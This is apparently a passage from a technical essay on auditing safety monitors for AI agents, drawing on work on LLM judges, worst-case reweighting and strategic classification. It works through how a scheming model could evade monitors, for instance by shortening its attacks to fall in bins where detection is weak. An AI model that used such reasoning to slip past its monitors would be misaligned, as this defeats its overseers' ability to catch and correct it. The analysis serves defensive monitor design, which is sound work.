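The 32B judge raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.876. The gains from the four smaller judges were not distinguishable from zero. This contrast alone does not show that the 32B judge is better, but all the judges rated the same trajectories, so Yan and colleagues could estimate the differences directly. The 32B judge's gain was 0.027 to 0.036 larger than the others', and all four intervals for the difference exclude zero. A 27B judge from another model family, Gemma 3, added 0.049, while the two smaller judges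 from that family added almost nothing.

Standalone AUROC would have been misleading here. When Yan and colleagues gave the 32B judge the terminal status, its standalone AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, but its gain over a baseline that already included the terminal status barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.056.

The last column comes from a stronger baseline with eight behaviour counters, including the number of file reads, searches and test runs, and the length of the submitted test. The 32B judge added only 0.020 to this baseline. Yan and colleagues conclude that counting behaviours can recover most of what the judge contributes.

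Their figures don't quite support this. If the counters contained the judge's information, adding them should have brought the baseline closer to the 0.876 reached with the judge, but the baseline only rose from 0.826 to 0.827. The gain shrank mainly because adding the counters to the model with the judge lowered its score from 0.876 to 0.847. One plausible reason is that the regression learned weights for the counters that did not transfer to new repositories. Two repositories supplied 91% of the successful tests, so the regression had little to learn from when one of them was left out. The 0.020 gain may therefore understate what the judge adds.

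The judge's gain also varied with the agent. It was 0.110 on the 4B agent's trajectories, 0.020 on the 8B agent's and 0.012 on the 14B agent's. Status and cost predicted the outcome much less well for the 4B agent (0.652, against 0.862 and 0.836 for the other two), which left the judge more to add. So Wiggins's warning applies even when no agent is trying to affect the measurement.

Two further results come closer to a stratified audit. All 208 successes were among the 722 tests that ran and failed, so only that terminal-status bin contains both outcomes. Within it, cost alone achieved an AUROC of 0.644, and the 32B judge raised this to 0.746. Yan and colleagues also found 46 pairs of trajectories with the same task, agent and terminal status but opposite outcomes. The judge scored the successful trajectory higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9 and the same in 11.

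### The refitting bootstrap and the permutation null

The intervals in the table of judges come from a refitting bootstrap. In a bootstrap, researchers draw a new random sample from their own data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. They do this many times and use the spread of results as a guide to the uncertainty. Yan and colleagues drew whole tasks because trajectories on the same task are not independent.

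A bootstrap that keeps the regression's predictions fixed accounts for chance in the choice of test tasks but not training tasks. A refitting bootstrap accounts for both, because the researchers fit the regression again on every draw. For the 32B judge, refitting widens the interval from 0.020–0.081 to 0.013–0.095, which still excludes zero. With the counters in the baseline, the fixed-prediction interval runs from 0.002 to 0.038, and the refitted one runs from −0.001 to 0.048, which includes zero. Yan and colleagues base their conclusion on the refitted interval, so they have not established a gain beyond the counters.

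They used a permutation null to find out how large a gain a useless score could produce by chance. They repeatedly shuffled the judge's scores between tasks, which breaks any link between score and outcome, and reran the prediction after each shuffle. Only 5% of the shuffled gains exceeded 0.008, and the actual gain was 0.050. This is strong evidence that the score carries some information beyond status and cost, but it doesn't show how much, and the bootstrap interval is more useful for that.

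An audit can also miss a real gain. Yan and colleagues checked for this with an artificial score that was as good on its own as the 32B judge. The artificial score added 0.053 on average, and they detected the gain in all 15 trials.

### Can a monitor fail on fixed data and still be useful?

The agents in this study were not adversaries, so they had no reason to change their cost or their counters. A scheming policy might change them, and then status and cost could predict much less and a judge might add far more than 0.050. However, the judge's scores could also become less accurate, in which case it might add less. We cannot tell from this study which would happen.

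A defender of fixed data can accept all this and still argue that a monitor that fails under these easy conditions needs no further testing. Collecting new attacks takes a lot of resources, and a team with many candidate monitors has to discard some of them early. The argument is rightly limited to monitors that fail, because redundant monitors can pass too. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when the baseline is a noisy measurement, regression often makes a redundant measure appear to add information. For example, if length is a rough proxy for task difficulty, a monitor that only tracks difficulty may seem to add information beyond length.

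Whether the reply works depends on what counts as failing. Monitor C from the three-bin example improves detection only in the short bin, so a team that looks only at the overall gain on the recorded mix would wrongly discard it. A team that examined each bin separately would keep C, because in the same recorded data it raises the number of short attacks caught from 5 to 30 out of 50. The 95% intervals for those rates, 4–21% and 46–72%, are far apart.

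The dataset has only five short attacks, so although C might raise the number caught from one to three, the team could not distinguish that from luck. The team should not count such a result as a failure, because it leaves the monitor untested in the short bin.

Small gains in every bin do not justify discarding a monitor either. Suppose a monitor E catches exactly the same recorded attacks as the existing monitoring, so it adds nothing in any bin, but the existing monitoring depends on length while E detects something in the attack that length does not affect. After the movement in the three-bin example, the existing monitoring catches 33% of attacks and E still catches 78.5%, so E now adds at least 45 points.

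Incremental value on recorded data can't show whether E is useful, because E overlaps completely with what the team already has. Yan and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their artificial score had a correlation of 0.613 with the baseline's predictions, and they failed to detect a gain in any of 30 trials. Their results for smaller judges have the same limitation. For example, the 14B judge with reasoning had an AUROC of 0.700 on its own, but its small gain over status and cost doesn't show what it could add if those features stopped predicting the outcome.

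E's performance within bins does reveal it, because E separates attacks from benign outputs of the same length. The reply therefore holds for a monitor whose own scores separate the two about as well as chance in every bin with enough attacks to test it. After attacks move to a new bin, such a monitor would become useful only if it recognised attacks there that it could not recognise before, even though it fails on the attacks already recorded in that bin. That could happen if the moved attacks are of a different kind, but without a specific reason to expect this, a team would do better to spend its money on fresh attacks for other monitors.

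## The case for judging by the worst mix of bins

An auditor who has only recorded attacks to work with can prepare for attacks shifting between bins by judging the monitoring on the least favourable mix of bins instead of the recorded mix. This only requires reweighting the bins, so the auditor doesn't need to collect new attacks. In the three-bin example, the monitoring misses 90% of the recorded short attacks, but the overall detection rate of 78.5% barely reflects this because only 5% of the recorded attacks are short.

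Li, Namkoong and Xia, whose method came up earlier as an alternative to guessing the mix, worked this out for predictive models in general. They mostly considered groups of people, but they list prompt length among the attributes that could define a group.

### Worst-case subpopulation performance

Let $P$ be the distribution of some attributes $Z$ in the recorded data. A subpopulation $Q$ qualifies if the data are a mixture of $Q$ and something else, with $Q$ making up a share of at least $\alpha$:

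$$P = a\,Q + (1-a)\,Q', \qquad a \ge \alpha$$

Write $\mu(Z)$ for the average loss among cases with attributes $Z$. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest average loss in any qualifying subpopulation:

$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\mu(Z)]$$

In an audit, the population is the recorded attacks, $Z$ is the length bin, and the loss is 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a caught one, so $\mu$ is the miss rate in each bin. The benign outputs and the threshold don't change, so the false-positive rate doesn't either.

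The mixture condition then caps each bin's share at its recorded share divided by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.30$, short attacks can rise from 5% of the total to at most 16.7%. To find the worst mix, the auditor sorts the bins by miss rate and takes attacks from the worst bin first, stopping at a share $\alpha$ of all attacks. With 1,000 recorded attacks and $\alpha = 0.30$, the auditor takes all 50 short attacks and all 250 medium ones. The monitoring misses 145 of those 300, or 48.3%. The miss rate is the ordinary 21.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 90% at $\alpha = 0.05$, where only the short attacks remain.

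Investors use the same quantity under the name conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It has a second form, called the dual:

$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the best $\eta$ is the miss rate at the edge of the worst share $\alpha$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.30$, $\eta$ is 40%. Only the short bin's miss rate exceeds this, by 50 points, and short attacks are 5% of the total, so the average excess is 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.30 gives 8.3, and adding the 40 gives 48.3% again. This saves no work with three bins, but with many attributes it replaces a search over every possible mix with a search over one number.

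### The certificate α*

A team with no good reason to pick one value of $\alpha$ can instead fix the highest miss rate it would accept and look for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst case still meets that limit. Li and colleagues call this value $\alpha^*$ a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better. If the limit is 40%, the existing monitoring has an $\alpha^*$ of about 0.38, because it misses about 153 of the worst 383 attacks (the 50 short ones, the 250 medium ones and 83 long ones).

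The certificate can also compare the two candidate monitors from the three-bin example. Monitor C raised detection of short attacks from 10% to 60%, and monitor D raised detection of long ones from 90% to 98%.

| | Miss rate at α = 1 | at α = 0.30 | at α = 0.05 | α* for a 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 21.5% | 48.3% | 90% | 0.38 |
| With C | 19.0% | 40.0% | 40% | 0 |
| With D | 15.9% | 48.3% | 90% | 0.37 |

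D looks better on the recorded mix, but C is better at any $\alpha$ below about 0.61, and D barely changes the certificate. The best argument for judging by the worst mix is that reweighting the same recorded attacks shows that C was the one to keep.

The auditor should calculate the worst mix using miss rates at the threshold in use, because bins with equal AUROCs can have different detection rates, and a worst-mix AUROC would not show that difference.

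### Estimating the worst case without bins

Bins make the first step easy because the auditor can count the misses in each one. Without bins, $Z$ might combine an exact length, a topic and a number of tool calls, and hardly any two attacks would share the same values. The auditor would then see whether the monitor caught each attack, but not the miss rate for attacks like it.

Li and colleagues therefore split the data and estimate in two stages. On one part, they train a model to predict the loss from the attributes. On the other, they use its predictions to select the worst share $\alpha$ and average the predicted losses there. Errors in the predictions carry over into that average, so they add a correction, called debiasing, equal to the average of actual minus predicted loss among the selected cases. If the model predicts a miss rate of 45% in the worst group and the monitor missed 50%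 of those attacks, the correction adds five percentage points. They then swap the roles of the two parts and average the results.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as it would for an ordinary average, even when the prediction model's error shrinks more slowly. They also provide confidence intervals. Caution is needed in applying the method to monitors, because they found that simple prediction models can underestimate the most extreme losses, and they did not thoroughly study losses that are only ever 0 or 1, such as whether a monitor missed an attack, which they left to future work.

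### A test on satellite images

The main evidence that the measure has predictive value comes from a task in which models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. Li and colleagues computed the worst-case loss on images from 2002–2013, then tested the models on images from 2016–2018. They built one set of models on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and tuned each to be about as accurate on the earlier images as an older network.

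| | Average loss, 2002–2013 | Loss on worst 10%, 2002–2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, matched to ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 |
| CLIP-based, matched to VGG-11 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 |

The average loss on the earlier images does not distinguish the models in either pair, but in both pairs the model with the lower loss on the worst 10% later did better. In another comparison, of four models, a different older network had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, at 2.44 against 2.78 for the CLIP-based model. On the later images, the older network did worse than the CLIP-based model, with a loss of 2.94 against 2.84, and on later images from Africa its loss was 4.46 against 3.08.

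This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Every comparison is between a CLIP-based model and older networks trained on one standard image collection, so the measure was right about the same contrast several times, and researchers already knew CLIP was robust. Also, nobody chose the later images to defeat the models.

### An adversary has no minimum size

For groups of people, $\alpha$ can represent the size of a real group. Li and colleagues also studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5%. A hospital can defend that choice because it matches an actual group of patients. At that level, the models' loss was up to six times their average loss.

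Nothing comparable limits an adversary. In the three-bin example, short attacks rose from 5% of the total to 60%, twelve times their recorded share, so the new mix qualifies only if $\alpha$ is 0.083 or less. Li and colleagues mention 20% as an example of a group size to protect. An auditor who set $\alpha$ to 0.2 would report a worst-case miss rate of 52.5%, but the adversary would achieve 67%.

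The auditor can lower $\alpha$ until no movement falls outside the set. But the worst mix then puts all its weight on the worst group, as *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains for groups of patients. In the example, this happens at $\alpha = 0.05$, and below that the measure is just the miss rate in the short bin.

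The certificate has a related problem, because it measures distance from the recorded mix. That mix is meaningful when the data are a sample of a hospital's patients, but in a collection of attacks it depends on what the makers happened to produce. If they had collected equal numbers of short, medium and long attacks, the same monitoring would miss 46.7% of them on average and fail the 40% limit at every $\alpha$.

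A common complaint about worst-case measures, that they can pick out mixes nobody would expect to meet, is weaker here than elsewhere. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example. In its worst case for a model that uses test orders to predict illness, doctors order fewer tests for the sick and more for the healthy, which they have no reason to do. But a scheming policy has a strong reason to reverse the link between length and misbehaviour if the monitoring relies on that link.

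### Which features belong in the mix

The result also depends on which attributes $Z$ includes. Adding attributes can only raise the worst case or leave it unchanged. At the extreme, each recorded attack is its own bin, and the worst share $\alpha$ includes the missed attacks before any others. This is close to conditional value-at-risk, which *DORO* (2021), a paper on training models for bad cases, describes as the expected loss on the worst $\alpha$ portion of the data. In the three-bin example, the monitoring misses 215 attacks, so at $\alpha = 0.30$ the worst case would be 215 out of 300, or 71.7%, instead of 48.3%. The higher figure assumes that an adversary can tell in advance which attacks will get through and choose them.

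An audit for movement should therefore put in $Z$ what the monitored model can change. Suppose users set the programming problem and the model attacks on all problems alike, choosing only the length. The auditor should then look for the worst mix of lengths while holding the mix of problems fixed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria define a worst case of this kind in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020). Their definition is useful, but Li and colleagues argue that the proof for the accompanying estimator contains errors and that the estimator does not remove the bias it is meant to remove. If the model can also choose which problems to attack on, the mix of problems belongs in $Z$ as well.

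### Empty bins and newcomers

Reweighting can only change the weight of attacks already in the dataset. Deleting the 50 short attacks from the three-bin dataset would not improve the monitoring, but the worst remaining bin would have a miss rate of 40%. The monitoring would then meet the 40% limit at every $\alpha$ and get a perfect certificate, and nothing in the certificate would indicate that short attacks exist.

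The method also assumes no within-bin effect. If attacks that move to another bin are still caught as often as before, a worst case of 90% getting through is far too high. It is too low if the monitor catches only 2% of attacks that move into the short bin, because an adversary that made all 1,000 attacks short would then get about 98% of them through.

Judging by the worst mix doesn't show a gain for monitor E of the previous section either, because E's recorded gain is zero in every bin and therefore zero under any weighting.

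### The worst bin is often the least certain

The error bound for Li and colleagues' estimator is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so it is twenty times as large at $\alpha = 0.05$ as at $\alpha = 1$. Li and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid this kind of difficulty, because the worst case depends on a share $\alpha$ of the data.

Pfohl and colleagues studied models that predict patient outcomes from hospital records. One model predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 212,140 patients, with an overall AUROC of 0.827 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.83). The lowest values by age were 0.73 for patients aged 18–30 (0.64 to 0.80) and 0.73 for those aged 75–90 (0.70 to 0.75). These intervals are too wide to show which age group has the lowest AUROC, or whether the model performs poorly for young adults or almost as well as it does overall.

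The younger group was not small. It had 24,638 patients, but fewer than 1% of them died. Pfohl and colleagues tested on a quarter of the data, which would hold only about 43 of those deaths. In a smaller intensive-care database, the 2021 preprint of the same study lists 873 patients aged 18–30 with a death rate of 5.6%, or about 12 deaths in a test set of that proportion, and the estimates for this group varied widely. An auditor should expect the same when attacks are the rare cases. A bin can hold thousands of benign outputs and still say little about detection if it has a dozen attacks. (The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too low, which an audit has to allow for in its design.)

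In the three-bin example, the 50 short attacks are enough to show a serious weakness, but five would not be.

A team also can't count on retraining with different weights to fix a weak bin. Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods meant to improve results for the worst group, including some that optimise for them directly. These methods rarely did better than ordinary training on all the data. They conclude that improving results for a particular group may require more data from that group or better measurements.

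### Whether a conservative figure is good enough

Defenders can argue that a safety decision should use a pessimistic figure, even if the worst mix is often too pessimistic. A team that wrongly distrusts its monitoring pays for extra human review, but wrongly trusting it lets attacks through. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about warfarin dosing. They let every recorded feature of a patient define the groups, which they call extra conservative, and justify this by the need to make dosing decisions that are safe for all patients. In their closing discussion, they concede that the measure may be too conservative when the attributes have a natural geometry, as lengths do.

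The reply is unconvincing because the figure is not always conservative. An empty bin, a harmful within-bin effect or too large an $\alpha$ can make it too optimistic. The search also covers only mixes of recorded attacks, but an adversary can write attacks unlike any in the dataset. A low worst-case miss rate is therefore weak evidence that monitoring is safe.

A high miss rate in the worst bin is much more informative than a low one. Someone has already produced short attacks that the monitoring misses nine times out of ten, so an adversary that can write more attacks like those can do at least that well, provided that the bin holds enough attacks to trust its rate. A team that finds such a high rate should look for a monitor like C, or collect more attacks in that bin, before it relies on the average. The urgency depends on whether the adversary can keep its attacks short and still achieve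 what it wants, which cannot be determined from $\alpha$.

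## The case for modelling what movement costs the adversary

A bin where monitoring is weak matters only if the adversary can put its attacks there and still achieve its aim. A short attack that nobody flags does no damage if it fails. On this view, the auditor should estimate what the adversary loses by moving between bins, work out which bins its attacks would end up in, and judge the monitoring in those bins.

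The two approaches described so far make extreme assumptions about this loss. An audit on the recorded mix treats movement as impossible, and an audit of the worst bin treats it as free. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, similarly criticise economists who protect a predictive model by keeping only features with a theoretical link to the outcome. These economists in effect assume that the kept features are infinitely costly to manipulate and the dropped ones cost nothing, but people can change most behaviour at some cost.

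### A game between a classifier and the people it judges

The standard model of such costs comes from strategic classification, which is also the source of the earlier distinction between causes and correlates. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

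Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives every input either +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Contestant receives an input $x$ and may change it to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. The best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big]$$

Contestant's payoff is 2 higher for acceptance than for rejection, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if reaching an accepted one costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that $f(\Delta(x))$ matches the true label of the original $x$, so the classifier has to predict that label from the changed features. In an audit, Jury's classifier is the monitor at its threshold, Contestant is the adversary, and acceptance means the monitor doesn't flag the output.

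The cost of changing a feature can be revenue the adversary loses rather than money it spends. Hardt and colleagues set costs this way when they tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Removing a web link has a high cost because the link may be the whole point of the message. Changing the number of words has a low cost because a spammer can write longer or shorter messages at will, so they set it at a tenth of the cost assigned to 11 of the 15 features. That low cost matters to an auditor who uses length as a baseline feature.

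Hardt and colleagues' classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the spammers' responses, and they call the exact cost values they used rather arbitrary.

### Which moves are possible

A simpler model specifies only which moves an agent can make. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a manipulation graph. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from $x$ to $x'$ means that an agent at $x$ can change to $x'$. If the classifier rejects an agent, the agent moves to a neighbouring node that the classifier accepts, or stays put if there is none.

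In the three-bin example, judging by the worst bin assumes that every attack can become short. Suppose instead that an attack can move only one bin, because a long attack would lose too much by becoming short. Of the 1,000 recorded attacks, the 700 long ones can become medium, and the 250 medium ones can join the 50 that are already short. If they all do, and the detection rate in each bin holds, the monitoring misses 280 of the 700 medium attacks and 270 of the 300 short ones. Overall detection falls from 78.5% to 45%, compared with 10% if every attack became short. Ruling out the move from long to short limits movement as $\alpha$ did in the last section, but it rests on a claim about attacks that an auditor can check.

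Limiting $k$, the largest number of moves open to any agent, also matters for training a classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the learner knows the graph of possible moves, strategic behaviour multiplies the number of examples it needs by at most roughly $\log k$. Without a bound on $k$, some classes of classifier that are extremely easy to learn from ordinary data become impossible to learn.

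### Testing each monitor on the attacks it would face

The usual way to train a classifier is to minimise its average error on recorded examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, use a strategic version:

$$\min_{f}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\Delta_f(x_i),\, y_i,\, f\big) + \lambda R(f)$$

For each candidate classifier $f$, the method moves every training example to where its owner would move it in response to $f$, then counts the errors on the moved examples. The last term is an optional penalty, for instance on complicated classifiers. Training is difficult because a tiny change in $f$ can cause a large jump in someone's best response, so Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the response with a smooth approximation.

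An auditor avoids that difficulty because they don't have to train anything. The auditor takes the monitor as given, moves each recorded attack to its best bin against that monitor, and calculates detection there. Two candidate monitors then no longer face the same attacks, so the audit loses one advantage of fixed data.

The method as described assumes that moving an example leaves its true outcome alone. Horowitz and Rosenfeld drop that assumption for causal features. Write $x_c$ for those features, $u$ for causes that nobody observes and $x^f$ for what a person's features become in response to $f$. The objective is

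$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x^f) \neq h^*(x_c^f,\, u)\}\big]$$

where $h^*$ determines the outcome after the change. In an audit, one outcome that can change is whether an attack achieves its aim. If an attack needs some length to succeed, length is a causal feature and shortening the attack makes it less likely to succeed.

Attacks that the adversary shortens may succeed at a different rate from the short attacks already recorded, just as they may be detected at a different rate. If the recorded ones succeed only 30% of the time because less capable models produced them, an adversary might shorten its long attacks without making them less likely to succeed. The monitoring misses 90% of the shortened attacks, so up to 90% could then get through and succeed, instead of the 27% that the recorded success rate suggests. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm relies on knowing which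 features are causal. It also uses data collected after people have responded to earlier classifiers, because the original data may contain little information about rarely used feature values.

### Measuring the cost of changing phone habits

Most of this literature assumes that the costs are known. Björkegren and colleagues measured them in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi.

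The experiment imitated apps in Kenya that use applicants' phone behaviour to decide on small loans. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of behaviour, including when they called or texted, but not what they said. Each week the app offered a challenge, and participants received a base payment of 100 Kenyan shillings plus anything they earned from it. In some weeks there was nothing to do, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent, up to a total of 250 shillings.

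Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square. A person who normally does something $\underline{x}$ times a week and earns $\beta$ for each time then chooses $x$ to maximise

$$\beta x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,(x - \underline{x})^2$$

and does it $\beta/\alpha$ times more than usual. A large response to a small payment means that $\alpha$, the cost, is low. The next step was to build two rules that guess a person's income from three behaviours. The ordinary rule fits normal behaviour as well as it can. The manipulation-aware rule fits the behaviour that people should adopt once they know the rule.

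| Behaviour | Estimated cost α | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each | Weight in ordinary rule | Weight in manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 1.7 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 26 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.058 | 17 | 0 | −0.121 |

Calls are much harder to change than texts, so the manipulation-aware rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. It was also 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability to change their behaviour as for someone at the 10th.

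In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the rule and others knew only the target. When participants could see the rule, the root mean squared error across three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity) was $4.93 for the ordinary rule and $4.31, or 13% lower, for the manipulation-aware rule. On normal behaviour, the ordinary rule had a slightly lower error, at $3.70 against $3.75.

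This is good evidence that measured costs can improve a rule, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison used 252 person-weeks with the ordinary rule and 216 with the manipulation-aware rule. The manipulation-aware rule also did better when participants could not see it ($3.80 against $4.00), possibly because it uses smaller weights, so part of its advantage may not come from anticipating manipulation. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income, since the three-behaviour rule explained about 2% of the variation.

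The cost model ranked the two rules correctly but predicted their errors less accurately. For income alone, it predicted an error of $4.66 for the ordinary rule once people could see it, and the actual error was $3.87. Across all three targets, it predicted $4.34, and the actual error was $4.93. An auditor who models costs should expect similar results and treat the exact figures with caution.

### The best response in the three-bin example

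Suppose an attack achieves its aim with probability 0.3 if it is short, 0.8 if it is medium and 1.0 if it is long, provided that nobody catches it. Write $s_b$ for this probability in bin $b$ and $d_b$ for the detection rate there. The chance that an attack both gets through and succeeds is its undetected success, $s_b(1-d_b)$:

- Short: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- Medium: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Long: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10

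An adversary that wants to succeed does best by using only the medium bin, although the monitoring is far weaker on short attacks. Mixing bins can't improve on this, because a mix's result is a weighted average of the three figures. The mostly short mix assumed earlier gives about 0.27, which is worse for the adversary than medium attacks alone, even though the monitoring catches 60% of those.

A new candidate, monitor F, would raise detection only in the medium bin, from 60% to 80%. The team could add F to monitor C, which raises detection of short attacks from 10% to 60%, or replace C with F. We assume the team can run both without flagging more benign outputs.

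| Monitoring | Short | Medium | Long | Adversary's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| With C | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| With F | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| With C and F | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The best monitor to add now depends on how the audit is done. On the recorded mix, monitor D, which improves detection of long attacks, adds the most (5.6 points, against 5.0 for F and 2.5 for C). In the worst bin, only C helps. Against an adversary that chooses its best bin, only F helps, and D adds nothing in any combination because long attacks are never the adversary's best choice.

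### Monitors that are useful only together

C looks redundant when the team tests it alone, because the adversary's best result stays at 0.32. But once F is in place, adding C lowers that result from 0.27 to 0.16. F also helps more when C is already in place, lowering the result by 0.16 instead of 0.05. A team that tested candidates one at a time against the existing monitoring would discard C without learning that it helps when combined with F.

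This doesn't happen on a fixed mix of attacks, where C and F catch attacks in different bins, so together they add 7.5 points of detection, the sum of their separate gains. The gains stop adding up when the adversary moves, because closing one bin helps only if the next-best bin is closed too. Whether a monitor is redundant therefore depends on which other monitors are running and what the adversary can do. The auditor has to test sets of monitors, which is manageable for a short list. Ten candidates make 1,024 sets, and once the auditor has recorded which attacks each monitor catches, comparing the sets takes only arithmetic.

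The arithmetic depends on what the auditor counts as a good result for the adversary. Multiplying $s_b$ by $1-d_b$ assumes that the attacks which get through are as likely to succeed as the caught ones would have been, and that being caught carries no penalty beyond the failed attack. If the penalty is more than a tenth of the value of success, short attacks become the adversary's best response, because the monitoring catches only 10% of them.

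C then has an odd effect. If the adversary loses a fifth as much from being caught as it gains from succeeding, adding C moves the attacks from the short bin to the medium one. Undetected success rises from 0.27 to 0.32, but the monitoring catches 60% of attacks instead of 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the team gains from catching an attack, for example because it can then withdraw the model.

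### When nobody knows the costs

The most serious objection to this approach is that the success probabilities in the example are invented, and a real auditor may not have much better estimates. If short attacks succeed with probability 0.36 instead of 0.30, the adversary's best response is the short bin, and F alone adds nothing. The value of using both monitors hardly changes, since together they still lower the adversary's best result from 0.32 to 0.16. A modest error in these probabilities can therefore reverse the conclusion about a single monitor without changing the conclusion about the pair.

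How much an adversary loses by changing the baseline features also differs between models, and the loss may shrink as models improve, because a more capable model may achieve the same aim in less text. If the success rate of short attacks rises to 0.5, the adversary's best result is 0.45, which C alone lowers to 0.32 and F alone does not lower. If attacks of any length always succeed, the best result is 0.90, in the short bin, and the calculation reduces to an audit of the worst bin.

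Theoretical work shows that learning a classifier is much harder when the possible moves are unknown. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies agents who differ in how far they can move. The learner can't minimise strategic error directly because it never sees all the moves open to each agent. If each agent can move only within a personal distance, and the learner sees the agent's features both before choosing a classifier and after the agent moves, the number of mistakes can grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. For more general kinds of movement, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, which in the worst case is no better than trying them one by one.

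Partial knowledge of the graph helps a good deal. Cohen and colleagues show that learning remains possible when the true graph is unknown but belongs to a known finite list, and that the extra data needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) studies a harder version in which the learner sees only the changed features. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, find that small errors in the graph do little harm to a learner's performance. These results concern training a classifier, so they apply to an audit only by analogy.

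Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest a more practical approach: choose a set of plausible costs and prepare for the worst of them. This is easy in the bin example because undetected success can only rise with $s_b$, so the auditor only needs an upper limit for each bin. With limits of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the adversary's best result is 0.45 with the existing monitoring, 0.36 with C, 0.45 with F and 0.20 with both. The approach is only as good as the limits, and an auditor who knows nothing about a bin has to set its limit at 1.0.

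Expert opinion may help to set these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low on average. Underestimating the costs would make an audit too pessimistic, which is the safer mistake. Nobody has shown that experts can estimate as accurately what a language model loses by changing the length of an attack, and any estimate could go out of date with the next model.

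In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, using rough estimates of manipulation costs worked much better than ignoring them, though the researchers deliberately chose a case in which ordinary methods fail. The ordinary rule's squared loss was 3,961 once people responded to it. The manipulation-aware rule's loss was 1.9 with the correct costs, and 10.8 when the assumed costs were twice the correct values and ignored links between behaviours.

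The cost of changing features may also depend on the defender's earlier decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that chooses a classifier twice, where the cost in the second round is uncertain and depends on the first choice. A team that adds monitors over time could face the same problem, since acting on its cost estimate may make that estimate invalid.

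### Adversaries that don't choose the best bin

An adversary may also fail to find its best response. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that exact best response is a poor model of how people behave. If borrowers responded perfectly to a credit-score cut-off, many would score just above it and none just below. American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620, show no such jump. Yelp restaurant ratings also show no jump where the site rounds up to the next half star.

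In one of their examples, however, scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers marking the papers nudged pupils over it. The jump disappeared after a reform of the marking. The teachers knew the rule exactly and had full control of the score. A model may have similar control over the length of its outputs, but it may have much less information about the monitor's detection rates.

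Participants in the Kenyan experiment struggled when they lacked this knowledge. The ordinary rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners did the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending about 14 more texts a week. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they illustrate the problem but don't prove it.

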